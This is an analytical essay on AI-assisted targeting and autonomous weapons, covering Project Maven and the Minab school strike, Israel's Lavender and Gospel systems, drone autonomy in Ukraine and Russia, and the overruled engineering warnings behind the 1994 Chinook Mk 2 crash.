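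Manson points out that an air force could hit this many targets without AI. But Centcom has said that AI shortened tasks that used to take hours or days, sometimes to seconds. Money.bg, citing the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, reports that about 20 people did in a few hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks.

Maven contained a copy of Anthropic's Claude. Military Times reports that the model ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If so, the software was also doing part of the lawyer's job. For a lawyer in a hurry, finding the flaw in a finished argument for a strike is harder than working out from the intelligence whether the strike would be legal.

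Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, complained that the press and Congress spent the first weeks asking whether Claude had picked a target, when the campaign ran on Maven, which nobody was arguing about any more. He has a point about where the attention went, since replacing Claude with another company's model would not have changed the database, the deadlines or the approval steps.

The military says people made every decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

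### What investigators have found about Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by 5 March an initial military inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation. The most detailed account comes from officials who took part in it and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's report as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

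The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. A US intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main target database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility seven years later. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, and only the full investigation could establish which image the staff used.

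Planners entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault, which left less time to finalise the list. Staff did much of the work in minutes, whereas preparing such lists had taken hours in past conflicts.

The officials also blamed an overreliance on AI. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times reported that former military officials had told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concluded that the available reporting does not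 establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

These accounts are consistent with each other. People had failed to correct a database, and the software let others act quickly on entries they believed somebody or something had checked. Maven is known to identify objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, but that weakness seems to have played no part, because the building's coordinates were already on file and nobody needed software to recognise it. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

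Centcom also had human reviewers, a team of ten who worked on preventing harm to civilians, until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts left only one. Such teams mapped the civilians around a target and looked for less dangerous ways to strike. Their reviews had become routine, though not mandatory, and nobody asked for one at Minab. The officials could not say whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

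The only known warning about Minab was an analyst's note from 2019, which those who planned and approved the strike apparently never saw. The analyst was describing changes at a site, not objecting to Maven or to an attack. A right of veto would not have helped, because the analyst did not know that anyone was planning a strike.

In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold back the Pentagon's report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress had draft bills that would force its release. Until the report is released, the finding that overreliance on AI contributed to the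 strike depends on anonymous officials who cannot be cross-examined.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel used at least two target-finding systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and facilities to target that militants are thought to use. It produces targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer compared the result to "a mass assassination factory", according to The Conversation, citing a 2023 report by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site.

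Lavender is software that proposes people as targets. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets.

The formal purpose of the army's Lavender system was to mark all suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including the lowest-ranking, as potential bombing targets. Fortune (2024) reported that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 according to how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The data behind it also included some Palestinian civil defence workers, which would tend to raise the scores of people who live and communicate like rescue workers.

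A person becomes a target only when their score passes a cut-off that someone has chosen. Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80, for example, would add everyone who scored in between to the list without changing the software, so engineers would have nothing new to test. At one point the list held as many as 37,000 people.

Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without finding out why the software had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each name before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp" (quoted in Longreads, 2024). Another, whom Abraham calls B., said that staff made fuller checks at first but later spent only a few seconds on verification (Common Dreams).

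The army reportedly knew that about one in ten of the people Lavender marked was not a militant. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target was male would rule out a woman who had been using a militant's phone, for example, but not any man the software had mistaken for a militant.

Even a correct identification put other people in danger. A third system, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people on Lavender's list and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. The 10 per cent figure does not count relatives and neighbours who died in a strike on a correctly identified target.

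The thinking behind these systems predates the war. In 2021 a man writing as Brigadier General Y.S., whom Abraham identified as the commander of the elite Israeli intelligence unit 8200, published a book about human-machine teams. Y.S. complained of a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in deciding whether to approve them, according to Progressive Hub, which reposted part of the investigation. Most safety engineers would consider human approval of targets a safeguard.

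The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, as Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI*. It replied that the computer's data is only advisory and that humans still make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Someone who approves a name in 20 seconds has still formally made the decision, so this reply contradicts the officers less directly than it seems to.

Fortune could not confirm the officers' claims. The 20-second figure is one man's account of his practice, and no independent body seems to have measured the error rate or established how many people on the list died in strikes that resulted from it. Still, the accounts of six sources with direct experience are substantial evidence, and the military's general answer does not refute their more specific claims.

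The army itself decided to rely on Lavender. There appears to be no public record of an engineer or a military lawyer objecting at the time. A journalist made the officers' criticism public six months into the war, after the army had relied on Lavender's lists during the first weeks of bombing.

### How approval can remain on paper while review time shrinks

An army can speed up the search for targets by buying more computers, but it cannot increase the number of trained reviewers as quickly. If the reviewers stay the same and the proposals multiply, each proposal gets less time:

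time per target = (reviewers × hours each works) / number of targets.

The table applies this to the daily capacities that Manson reported for Maven. It is based on a hypothetical arrangement of 20 people each working 12 hours a day, and leaves out the commanders and lawyers who also take part.

| Targets per day | Staff time for each target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 14 minutes |
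| 5,000 | about 3 minutes |

This can happen even when an officer still has to approve each name. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names on Lavender's list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At half an hour per name, the job would take that officer about nine years. An army that wanted to use the whole list within weeks had to find hundreds of reviewers, cut names from the list or spend less time on each one.

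As the number of proposals rises and reviews get shorter, there are also more mistakes to catch, and reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose that one proposal in ten is wrong, and that a reviewer with two hours catches eight mistakes out of ten. At 100 proposals a day, two wrong targets are approved. If a reviewer with three minutes catches only one mistake in ten, then at 5,000 proposals a day 450 wrong targets are approved. The number of proposals is 50 times higher, and the number of wrongly approved targets is 225 times higher. These error rates are invented, but the two effects multiply whatever the exact figures are.

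More time would not be enough if reviewers saw only the data the software used. At Minab, the database listed the site as belonging to the Revolutionary Guard. A recent satellite photograph would quickly have given an officer reason to doubt that entry, but studying the entry for longer would not. Lavender's reviewers did not have to look at the raw intelligence, so they had little to compare its output with. US operators increasingly click "accept" without seeing what the machine has found or why, according to GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*.

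Once operators accept nearly everything the software proposes, it has almost as much influence over who dies as an autonomous weapon would. Under the US safety standard, it would still keep the lower rating given to software that merely informs a decision until somebody reassessed it. The share of proposals that operators reject is one sign of whether the software has gained this influence. If about 10 per cent of a list is wrong and operators reject almost nothing, they are not checking it.

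The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. But according to NDTV, the targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. With such systems, a strike would go ahead even if the human ran out of time to review it.

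## How has war pushed autonomy into drones and guns that attack people?

In Gaza and in the US campaign against Iran, officers still approved the targets, though often too quickly to check much. In Ukraine, drone crews often lose the radio link before their weapon reaches its target, because the Russian and Ukrainian armies jam each other's signals. Both armies have therefore fitted drones with software that can finish an attack without a pilot. If software can recognise and follow a tank, an army can also let it search for tanks on its own, and much the same software works on people.

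### Why jamming creates a demand for autonomy

The typical attack drone of this war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches video from the camera and steers the drone into the target. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, so an enemy can break the connection by broadcasting stronger noise on the same frequencies.

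Pilots tend to lose the link to their drones shortly before impact. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a pilot and a jammer transmit with equal power, a drone 10 kilometres from the pilot and one kilometre from the jammer receives noise 100 times stronger than the pilot's commands. Hills and buildings also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

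The drone's own movements can break the link too. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that the antenna on the Hornet, a medium-range attack drone with a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose the satellite in a steep dive.

Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable adds weight and can snag. Others fly to preset coordinates, which is little use against a moving target. Onboard software avoids both problems. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, said in Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* that his ministry wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones. He said the priority was getting drones to their targets without a connection, and "automated missions" would come next.

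Drone pilots are also targets, and Russia has reportedly formed a unit, Rubicon, to find and attack Ukrainian operators. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov said he wanted operators to be able to control drones at the front from any city in Ukraine, with autonomy to follow.

### From a pilot to terminal guidance

In the simplest arrangement, a human pilots the drone throughout and can steer it away as long as the video feed lasts. Many of the robots in the war in Ukraine still work this way. In spring 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cautioned that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", and noted that soldiers had steered the ground robots by remote control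 in a similar attack in December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise describes a new class of low-cost, long-range drones under direct human control.

With terminal guidance, the operator marks a target on the screen. The software then tracks it from frame to frame in the video and corrects the drone's course, even if the drone loses its link to the operator. Business Insider describes one such module, the TFL-1, sold by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. According to The Decoder, one of the company's navigation modules costs $50 to $100 and is in mass production. Zhluktenko said that many Ukrainian drones now have this kind of target lock, and that humans still largely controlled every system on the battlefield.

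Under US policy a drone with a target lock is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, but that person may be unable to change the decision. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by a Washington research institute, puts the average range of target recognition in combat at about one kilometre. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 36 seconds. If the link fails at the start and a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands within those 36 seconds, the operator can't see him surrender or call off the attack.

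Recognition software can also influence an operator's choice of target before he makes it. A Radio Svoboda report quoted someone praising AI for putting a box around a target from a kilometre away, when the operator might not see the target at all. An operator who confirms a target he cannot make out relies on the software much as the officers who approved Lavender's lists did.

### How much does terminal guidance improve hit rates?

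The most cited figures come from a CSIS study of the war up to about the end of 2024. CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the rate of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. It based the study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and US manufacturers. The manufacturers sell the navigation modules and the officials want more of them, so both have an interest in high figures.

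The numbers are also only roughly consistent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an army needs on average 1/*p* drones for each success. That means five to ten drones at a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent, and between one and two at 70 to 80 per cent. CSIS says that one or two drones can now often do what used to take eight or nine, which implies an earlier success rate of about 12 per cent. But it also says that autonomous navigation makes success three to four times more likely, which holds only if the earlier rate was near 20 per cent.

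A large improvement is still plausible because the software removes a main cause of failure, but nobody appears to have published a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without it. CSIS adds that precision is not very high, and that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which matters if civilians are nearby. The rate also includes every drone that reached what the operator had marked, even if that was the wrong person.

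The modules also allow less skilled soldiers to fly drones effectively. According to CSIS, training takes between half an hour and a day, whereas pilots once needed many hours of flight practice. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

### The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

A weapon goes beyond terminal guidance when its software searches an area and selects what to attack. The best-documented combat case is a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was to pick its exact target, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar,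 who studies military AI at CSIS, told Kramer this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of the article, lists several pieces of evidence for this account. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside. The computer from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images it used for navigation and code that they said showed which targets the software had learned to recognise.

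The missing antennas show that nobody was steering at the end, but not that software chose the target, since a missile flying to preset coordinates doesn't need an antenna for an operator either. The computer alone is not enough evidence. Ukrainian intelligence has found the same type of computer in a Russian attack drone, the V2U, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. It has also found a Jetson computer in Shahed-type drones, where it is "believed" to allow target recognition, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. The claim that the Zaporizhzhia drone selected its own target therefore depends mainly on the code, which Ukrainian officials described to the reporters. The Times photographed modules from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that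 killed the three people.

Even if all of this is right, nobody had set the software to attack people. According to The Insider, another Russian outlet, the drone was looking for propane tanks, failed to steer around a building and exploded nearby. Whether it was fully autonomous is also debatable. The operators had chosen one petrol station, and a lawyer could call the tanks there a specific group of targets, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Either way, a rule that allows autonomous weapons to attack only objects would not have protected the three people who died.

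### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The only specific claim that software has selected and killed soldiers in Ukraine comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He told New Scientist that in 2024 Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions in a "Terminator Mode", with no video from the drones and no connection to them. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports.

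Kokhanovskyy supplies such technology, and he spoke two years later at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, his statements are the only evidence that the attack took place. A CSIS study covering the same year found no full autonomy on the battlefield, though its interviewers could easily have missed a single secret test. If his description of the software is accurate, the software could not have spared a wounded soldier or a medic. People could use the drones sent to inspect the site afterwards to count bodies, but they could hardly have learned what the dead had been doing when the weapons struck.

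Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify the target in the final stage. It is not clear who authorised the 2024 test or what rules applied then. Officials at the same press event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to loosen the ban.

Fedorov, who became defence minister in January 2026, has also said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets by themselves. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

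| Who selects the target | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot, who also steers until impact | In wide use | In wide use |
| An operator, after which software finishes the attack | In wide use | In use on several types of drone |
| Software, among objects | Tests in Crimea, according to Fedorov | Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainian investigators |
| Software, among people | One attack in 2024, according to a manufacturer | No publicly known case |

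### What developers, soldiers and ministers asked for

Kokhanovskyy described a drone that needed no operator after launch, while The Fourth Law's module requires an operator to choose the target first. The difference may be one of principle, but The Fourth Law may equally have built what most customers wanted and the rules allowed.

Fedorov has been the most prominent advocate of going further. In *Enter the killer robots*, an earlier New York Times article, he told Kramer that "autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons" and that countries that possess them will be protected. He said the risks were "not as high as you think". His aides said that, for now, the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers.

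The recognition models seem to emphasise equipment rather than be limited to it. According to The Decoder's summary of the CSIS study, they can already identify infantry. The ministry has also given companies from allied countries access to more than five million annotated battlefield videos for training AI models. Some of the videos show people running or hiding as a drone approaches. A developer could use this footage to teach software to hunt people, and possibly also to recognise someone who is surrendering. Fedorov's strategy provides a motive for teaching software to hunt people. He wanted to raise Russian casualties from about 35,000 a month to more than 50,000, which the army cannot do by destroying unoccupied equipment.

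Soldiers disagreed, mostly about what would work. Kyrylo Veres, who commands a brigade that adopted FPV drones early, was glad to have a minister to whom "we don't have to explain anything". Other commanders thought a rapid move to unmanned fighting had little to do with the mud and casualties of the trenches. Analysts told Kramer that Fedorov and the generals were in a power struggle. Zelensky dismissed Fedorov in a government reshuffle in July 2026, according to NPR's *Zelenskyy fires Ukraine's tech-savvy defense minister in government reshuffle*, which does not link the decision to autonomous weapons.

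In Ukraine, a civilian minister and some manufacturers have pressed for more autonomy, and part of the military command has resisted. No public account describes a commander overruling a Ukrainian engineer who objected to letting software select people as targets. The software's authority has grown through equipment orders that each solved a real problem at the front. Russia's engineers may have objected to the drones in Zaporizhzhia, but outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

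### A sentry gun in Korea

In 2006, in peacetime, the South Korean company Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border with North Korea. It combined cameras, voice recognition and a machine gun, and could reportedly ask an intruder for a password and recognise raised arms as surrender. Early descriptions mentioned an automatic mode in which it could fire without an operator. In 2010 a company spokesman denied this, saying that the gun could watch automatically but could not fire on its own at what it detected.

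The two accounts may be compatible, because a manufacturer can build in an automatic mode that the army keeps locked. South Korea treated the project as secret, so outsiders could not check. Either way, the designers had an easier task than anyone building a drone for use in a Ukrainian village, because they could treat anyone who crossed the line in the demilitarised zone as an enemy. Some people who cross, however, are North Koreans trying to defect.

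The developer's position is clearer for the Super aEgis II, a gun turret from another South Korean company, DoDAAM. One of its engineers said in 2015 that the original version could fire by itself, so the company had been willing to sell the gun without a safeguard. Customers were afraid the gun would make a mistake and asked for safeguards, and DoDAAM made the operator enter a password before the turret could shoot. The customers asked for this at a time when they were not losing a war and jamming was not cutting the turret's connection to its operator.

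### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many people date the first autonomous attack on human beings to Libya in 2020, because of one passage in a report that a UN panel of experts published in March 2021. The panel wrote that forces allied with the UN-recognised government pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar, and that combat drones, or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 quadcopter, "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and soldiers. It also said that these weapons could attack without a data link to the operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

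The passage does not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, or that one was choosing its own targets when it attacked. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit the troops, and "remotely engaged" could mean a pilot was in control. A drone with terminal guidance can also attack without a data link, after an operator has marked the target. The word "find" suggests more autonomy than that, but it describes what the weapon could do, and the panel did not publish evidence, such as recovered software, of what the weapon did. STM, the manufacturer, later said the Kargu-2 attacks only when an operator tells it to. Companies often advertise autonomy to buyers and play it down after a scandal, so this denial does not settle the matter either.

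Libya and Zaporizhzhia are therefore both weak evidence that software has selected people to attack. In Libya, soldiers were under attack, but nobody has shown that software selected them. In Zaporizhzhia, there is fairly good evidence that software selected the targets, but it was searching for propane tanks, not people.

### Ukraine's argument from necessity

Ukrainians who want to go beyond terminal guidance argue that their country's survival depends on it. Russia invaded, and it has many more soldiers. According to CSIS, the Ukrainian military sees removing its people from direct combat as an existential necessity, and its officers share this view so widely that it guides purchases without a written strategy. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a popular motto, "Let the robots fight". Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that machines increasingly held the front line by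 early 2026.

Terminal guidance only partly solves the shortage of people, because somebody must still find and mark each target while the link works. Software that selects targets would let one person send out many drones, and it would work where jamming is too strong for video to get through. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, so Ukraine might fall behind if it holds back. If jamming rules out a piloted drone, the army may instead fire an artillery shell, which has no means of identifying what it is about to hit. For this reason, some experts quoted by Kramer think that weapons should one day be required to carry AI. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

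This argument is strong for some uses, such as intercepting Shaheds. These long-range attack drones carry no crew, cannot surrender, and will hit a city if nobody stops them. In June 2026, Fedorov announced that an interceptor had destroyed one with 95 per cent of the process automated, from launch to impact. The operator's part was one click, according to the headline of Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). But the need to shoot down Shaheds does not create a need for software that selects soldiers as targets.

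The hit rates also support terminal guidance much more than they support letting drones choose their own targets. The improvement CSIS reports came from drones whose targets people had chosen. Nobody has published comparable figures for drones that choose their own, and the one attack Kokhanovskyy described used ten drones to hit about two soldiers and a truck. An academic consulted by New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown that keeping humans involved works better. That is a guess, because the ban could also explain why the army did not repeat the test.

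The comparison with artillery holds only if commanders send the drones where they would otherwise have fired shells. Because the drones are so cheap, commanders may also send them into villages they would not have shelled. The law of war gives a defender no more freedom in choosing targets than an attacker, so a Ukrainian weapon that cannot recognise a surrendering soldier has the same legal problem as a Russian one.

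Hoskins also calls the requirement for a human in the loop "nonsensical", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, Ukraine's rule protects people less than it appears to, and dropping it would do less harm. His criticism is much stronger when software proposes the target than when an operator finds it unaided and uses a target lock only for the approach. In the second case, a person still makes a real decision about what to attack, and the lock still defeats most jamming.

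Each side's progress gives the other a reason to hurry. CSIS found that an adversary can copy drone hardware within weeks, though encryption slows the copying of software. Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, warned of an uncontrollable arms race in a speech cited in War Room (2025), the US Army War College's journal. Ukraine could reasonably reply that losing the war wouldn't end such a race. But companies from allied countries can now train models on Ukraine's battlefield footage in return for sharing the models with Ukraine. Their other customers may one day buy software trained on that footage, even if they don't face an invasion themselves.

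## What happened when military safety warnings were overruled or ignored?

There is no public record of an engineer objecting to Project Maven, Lavender or Ukraine's drones and being overruled. Records on older weapons and aircraft are fuller because courts, parliaments and outside scientists asked to see the files after accidents and near misses. In Britain, officials released a helicopter into service even though test engineers would not support the decision. In the United States, weapon designers spent about 16 years asking for safer nuclear bombs. In 2003, the US Army went to war with an air-defence system that had trouble recognising friendly aircraft, as many exercises had already shown.

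### The engineers who could not support the Chinook Mk 2

The Chinook is a large transport helicopter with two rotors and two engines. In the early 1990s Boeing was rebuilding the Royal Air Force's Chinooks to a new standard, called the Mk 2 or HC-2. The rebuilt engines had a Full Authority Digital Electronic Control system (FADEC), whose software regulates the flow of fuel. A fault in this system could make an engine lose power or run too fast.

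The Ministry of Defence had its new aircraft tested at Boscombe Down, an airfield in Wiltshire. As in the US system, the engineers there gave advice but did not sign the approvals. *The Mull of Kintyre Review*, an independent inquiry (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011), describes how the engineers advised a project team, which made its own recommendation. A senior procurement official, the Controller Aircraft, then released the aircraft to the armed forces, and the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff authorised squadrons to fly it.

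Boscombe Down could not support the release that the project team drafted in 1993. Its engineers could not verify that the FADEC software did what it was supposed to do, or adequately estimate how often it would malfunction, and they called the risk "unquantifiable". They did not predict that the software would cause a crash. Like the engineers who argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, they lacked the data to prove either danger or safety. Computer Weekly's *Chinook Mk2* (2010) published documents from 1993 in which two senior managers at Boscombe Down condemned the software more bluntly than any previously known official paper.

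Boscombe Down also recommended precautions to reduce the risk. Before take-off, crews should run extra checks on the system that stops an engine from overspeeding. The helicopter should weigh no more than 18 tonnes, so that it could still land if one engine failed. If an engine switched to its backup mode or behaved oddly, the crew should land as soon as possible. The engineers warned that the "Engine Fail" light might come on when nothing was wrong, in which case it should go out after 12 seconds.

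Sir Donald Spiers, the Controller Aircraft, issued an interim release on 9 November 1993 that made these precautions compulsory. Sir Anthony Bagnall, the Assistant Chief of the Air Staff, then authorised the RAF to fly the helicopter. *Chinook ZD576 Mull of Kintyre 2 June 1994*, a campaigner's account, dates this authorisation to 22 November. The campaigner also claims that crews had been flying the helicopter since October and asks who authorised those flights.

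Spiers therefore released the helicopter against the engineers' advice, but followed their advice on how to fly it. The decision was more careful than the word "overruled" suggests. The weight limit, for example, directly reduced the danger from a failed engine. But none of the precautions repaired the software, and several relied on the pilots to notice a fault and react correctly. The US safety standard ranks such procedures last among its remedies. The false warning light shows why, because the crew must wait 12 seconds to find out whether an engine has really failed, and at 174 knots a helicopter travels more than a kilometre in that time.

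The RAF badly needed the aircraft. Boeing was returning rebuilt Chinooks late, so squadrons had fewer to fly, and the army in Northern Ireland had moved most of its troops by helicopter since a bomb attack on a bus in 1988. Philip and colleagues call the changeover "fraught and to some degree chaotic". One alternative was to keep flying the older helicopters, but an internal RAF review in August 1992 had found them unreliable, with poor manuals and weak control over modifications. Spiers considered all the advice he had, and the shortage probably influenced him, although that is an inference from the circumstances.

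### The crash on the Mull of Kintyre

On 31 May 1994 a rebuilt Chinook, ZD576, arrived at RAF Aldergrove in Northern Ireland. Two days later it took off for Fort George, near Inverness, with four crew and 25 passengers who worked in security and intelligence in Northern Ireland. Seventeen minutes into the flight it hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in western Scotland, killing everyone on board.

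The crew had planned to fly low and navigate by sight. A yachtsman saw the helicopter flying level below the clouds, towards a headland that was in cloud above about 250 feet. Somebody on board then switched the navigation computer to the next waypoint. The computer would have shown that the crew should steer left, but the helicopter kept going towards the hill. Judging by its recorded speed, it hit the ground about 20 seconds later. It was climbing at about 1,000 feet a minute, so it would have needed nearly two minutes to reach the safe altitude of 2,400 feet. About four seconds before impact, the nose went up sharply, at full power.

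This sequence fits a crew who misjudged the weather or the climb, but it could also fit one distracted by a fault or unable to turn. The helicopter carried neither a cockpit voice recorder nor a flight data recorder, so nobody knows what the pilots saw, said or tried to do.

A. N. Cable, a civilian accident investigator, examined the wreckage and found that both engines had been working normally at the time of the crash. This is evidence against the theory that the software caused an engine failure, but it does not rule out a brief fault or a false warning that distracted the pilots at the wrong moment. Cable found no sign of any malfunction that could have contributed, except possibly in the radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground. But fire had damaged most of the fuselage, and Cable, who described the evidence as "remarkably thin", could not confirm that the helicopter had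 been in working order or rule out that its controls had jammed.

No inquiry has established why ZD576 crashed, and nobody has proved that the engine software was the cause.

### How the RAF came to blame the pilots

The RAF's board of inquiry thought the crew had most probably chosen too slow a climb, but found too little evidence to call anyone negligent. Two senior officers, Sir John Day and Sir William Wratten, reviewed its report in 1995 and concluded that both pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had been "negligent to a gross degree". RAF rules allowed such a finding against dead aircrew only if there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". Philip and colleagues found that Day had disregarded Cable's statement that nobody could verify the helicopter's condition, and had relied on his own judgement.

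The burden of proof fell on different people before and after the crash. In 1993 officials released the helicopter although its engineers could not show that the software was safe. In 1995 the reviewing officers assumed that there had been no fault because there was no evidence of one. Both times, superiors made the decision they wanted despite the uncertainty that their technical specialists reported.

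The engineers also faced some hostility. Days after the crash, a senior RAF officer drafted a memo contrasting Boscombe Down's "ongoing stance towards the Mk2" with the efforts of the front line, according to Campaign4Change, a campaigning blog. Officers who had to find helicopters for the next day's flights had reason to be frustrated, but an official who sees test engineers as unhelpful is unlikely to look closely at their findings.

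Later inquiries rejected the finding of negligence. In 1996 a Scottish sheriff could not determine the cause of the crash. In 2000 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee called the helicopter's acceptance into service flawed. In 2011 Philip and colleagues recommended that the government set the finding aside and consider apologising to the pilots' families. The government withdrew the finding.

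However, the 2011 review did not endorse the claim that a faulty helicopter had killed its crew and passengers. In its view, the board of inquiry had taken the problems with the engine software seriously, and the ministry was already dealing with them. Liam Fox, the defence secretary who had commissioned the review, told the House of Commons that it gave no support to claims of a conspiracy to hide technical shortcomings. He pointed to the Chinook's excellent safety record since the crash, as Parallel Parliament's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011) records. That safety record is weak evidence about the helicopter that crashed in June 1994, because the manufacturer later updated the software. The ministry gave the Mk 2 its full release only in September 1998.

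### What the families are still trying to find out

The families' present case depends more on what staff at Boscombe Down were saying in the days before the crash than on the wreckage. According to the campaigner, Boscombe Down's crews stopped flying their own Mk 2s from 7 March to 20 April 1994, and again on 1 June. On the day of the crash, somebody there stated "in strong terms that the HC2 should not be flown", in the words of a High Court judgment quoted in West Coast Today's *'Meet us and listen'*.

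Philip and colleagues describe the same period more calmly, writing that halts in test flying were not unusual and did not cancel squadrons' existing clearances. In October 1994 Boscombe Down accepted the manufacturers' explanations and resumed its flights without asking for new restrictions. They describe the rules fairly, but a message that nobody should fly the helicopter goes well beyond a pause in testing. It matters who received that message, and whether anyone with the power to stop the flight read it before take-off. If nobody did, the warning went unheeded, whereas officials had received the 1993 objection and decided against it.

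West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary* reports that the Chinook Justice Campaign, a group of relatives, applied for a judicial review in September 2025 to challenge the government's refusal to hold a new inquiry. As a minister, Fox had told Parliament that the 2011 review did not support claims of a cover-up, but in June 2026 he said that he and the review's members might have been misled about whether the helicopter was airworthy. Baroness Liddell and Lord Bruce, two of the review's four members, have also called for a further investigation.

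The families lost in court in July 2026. The judge did not assess their evidence but ruled that they had applied too late, according to West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on*. Their solicitor said they would go to the European Court of Human Rights.

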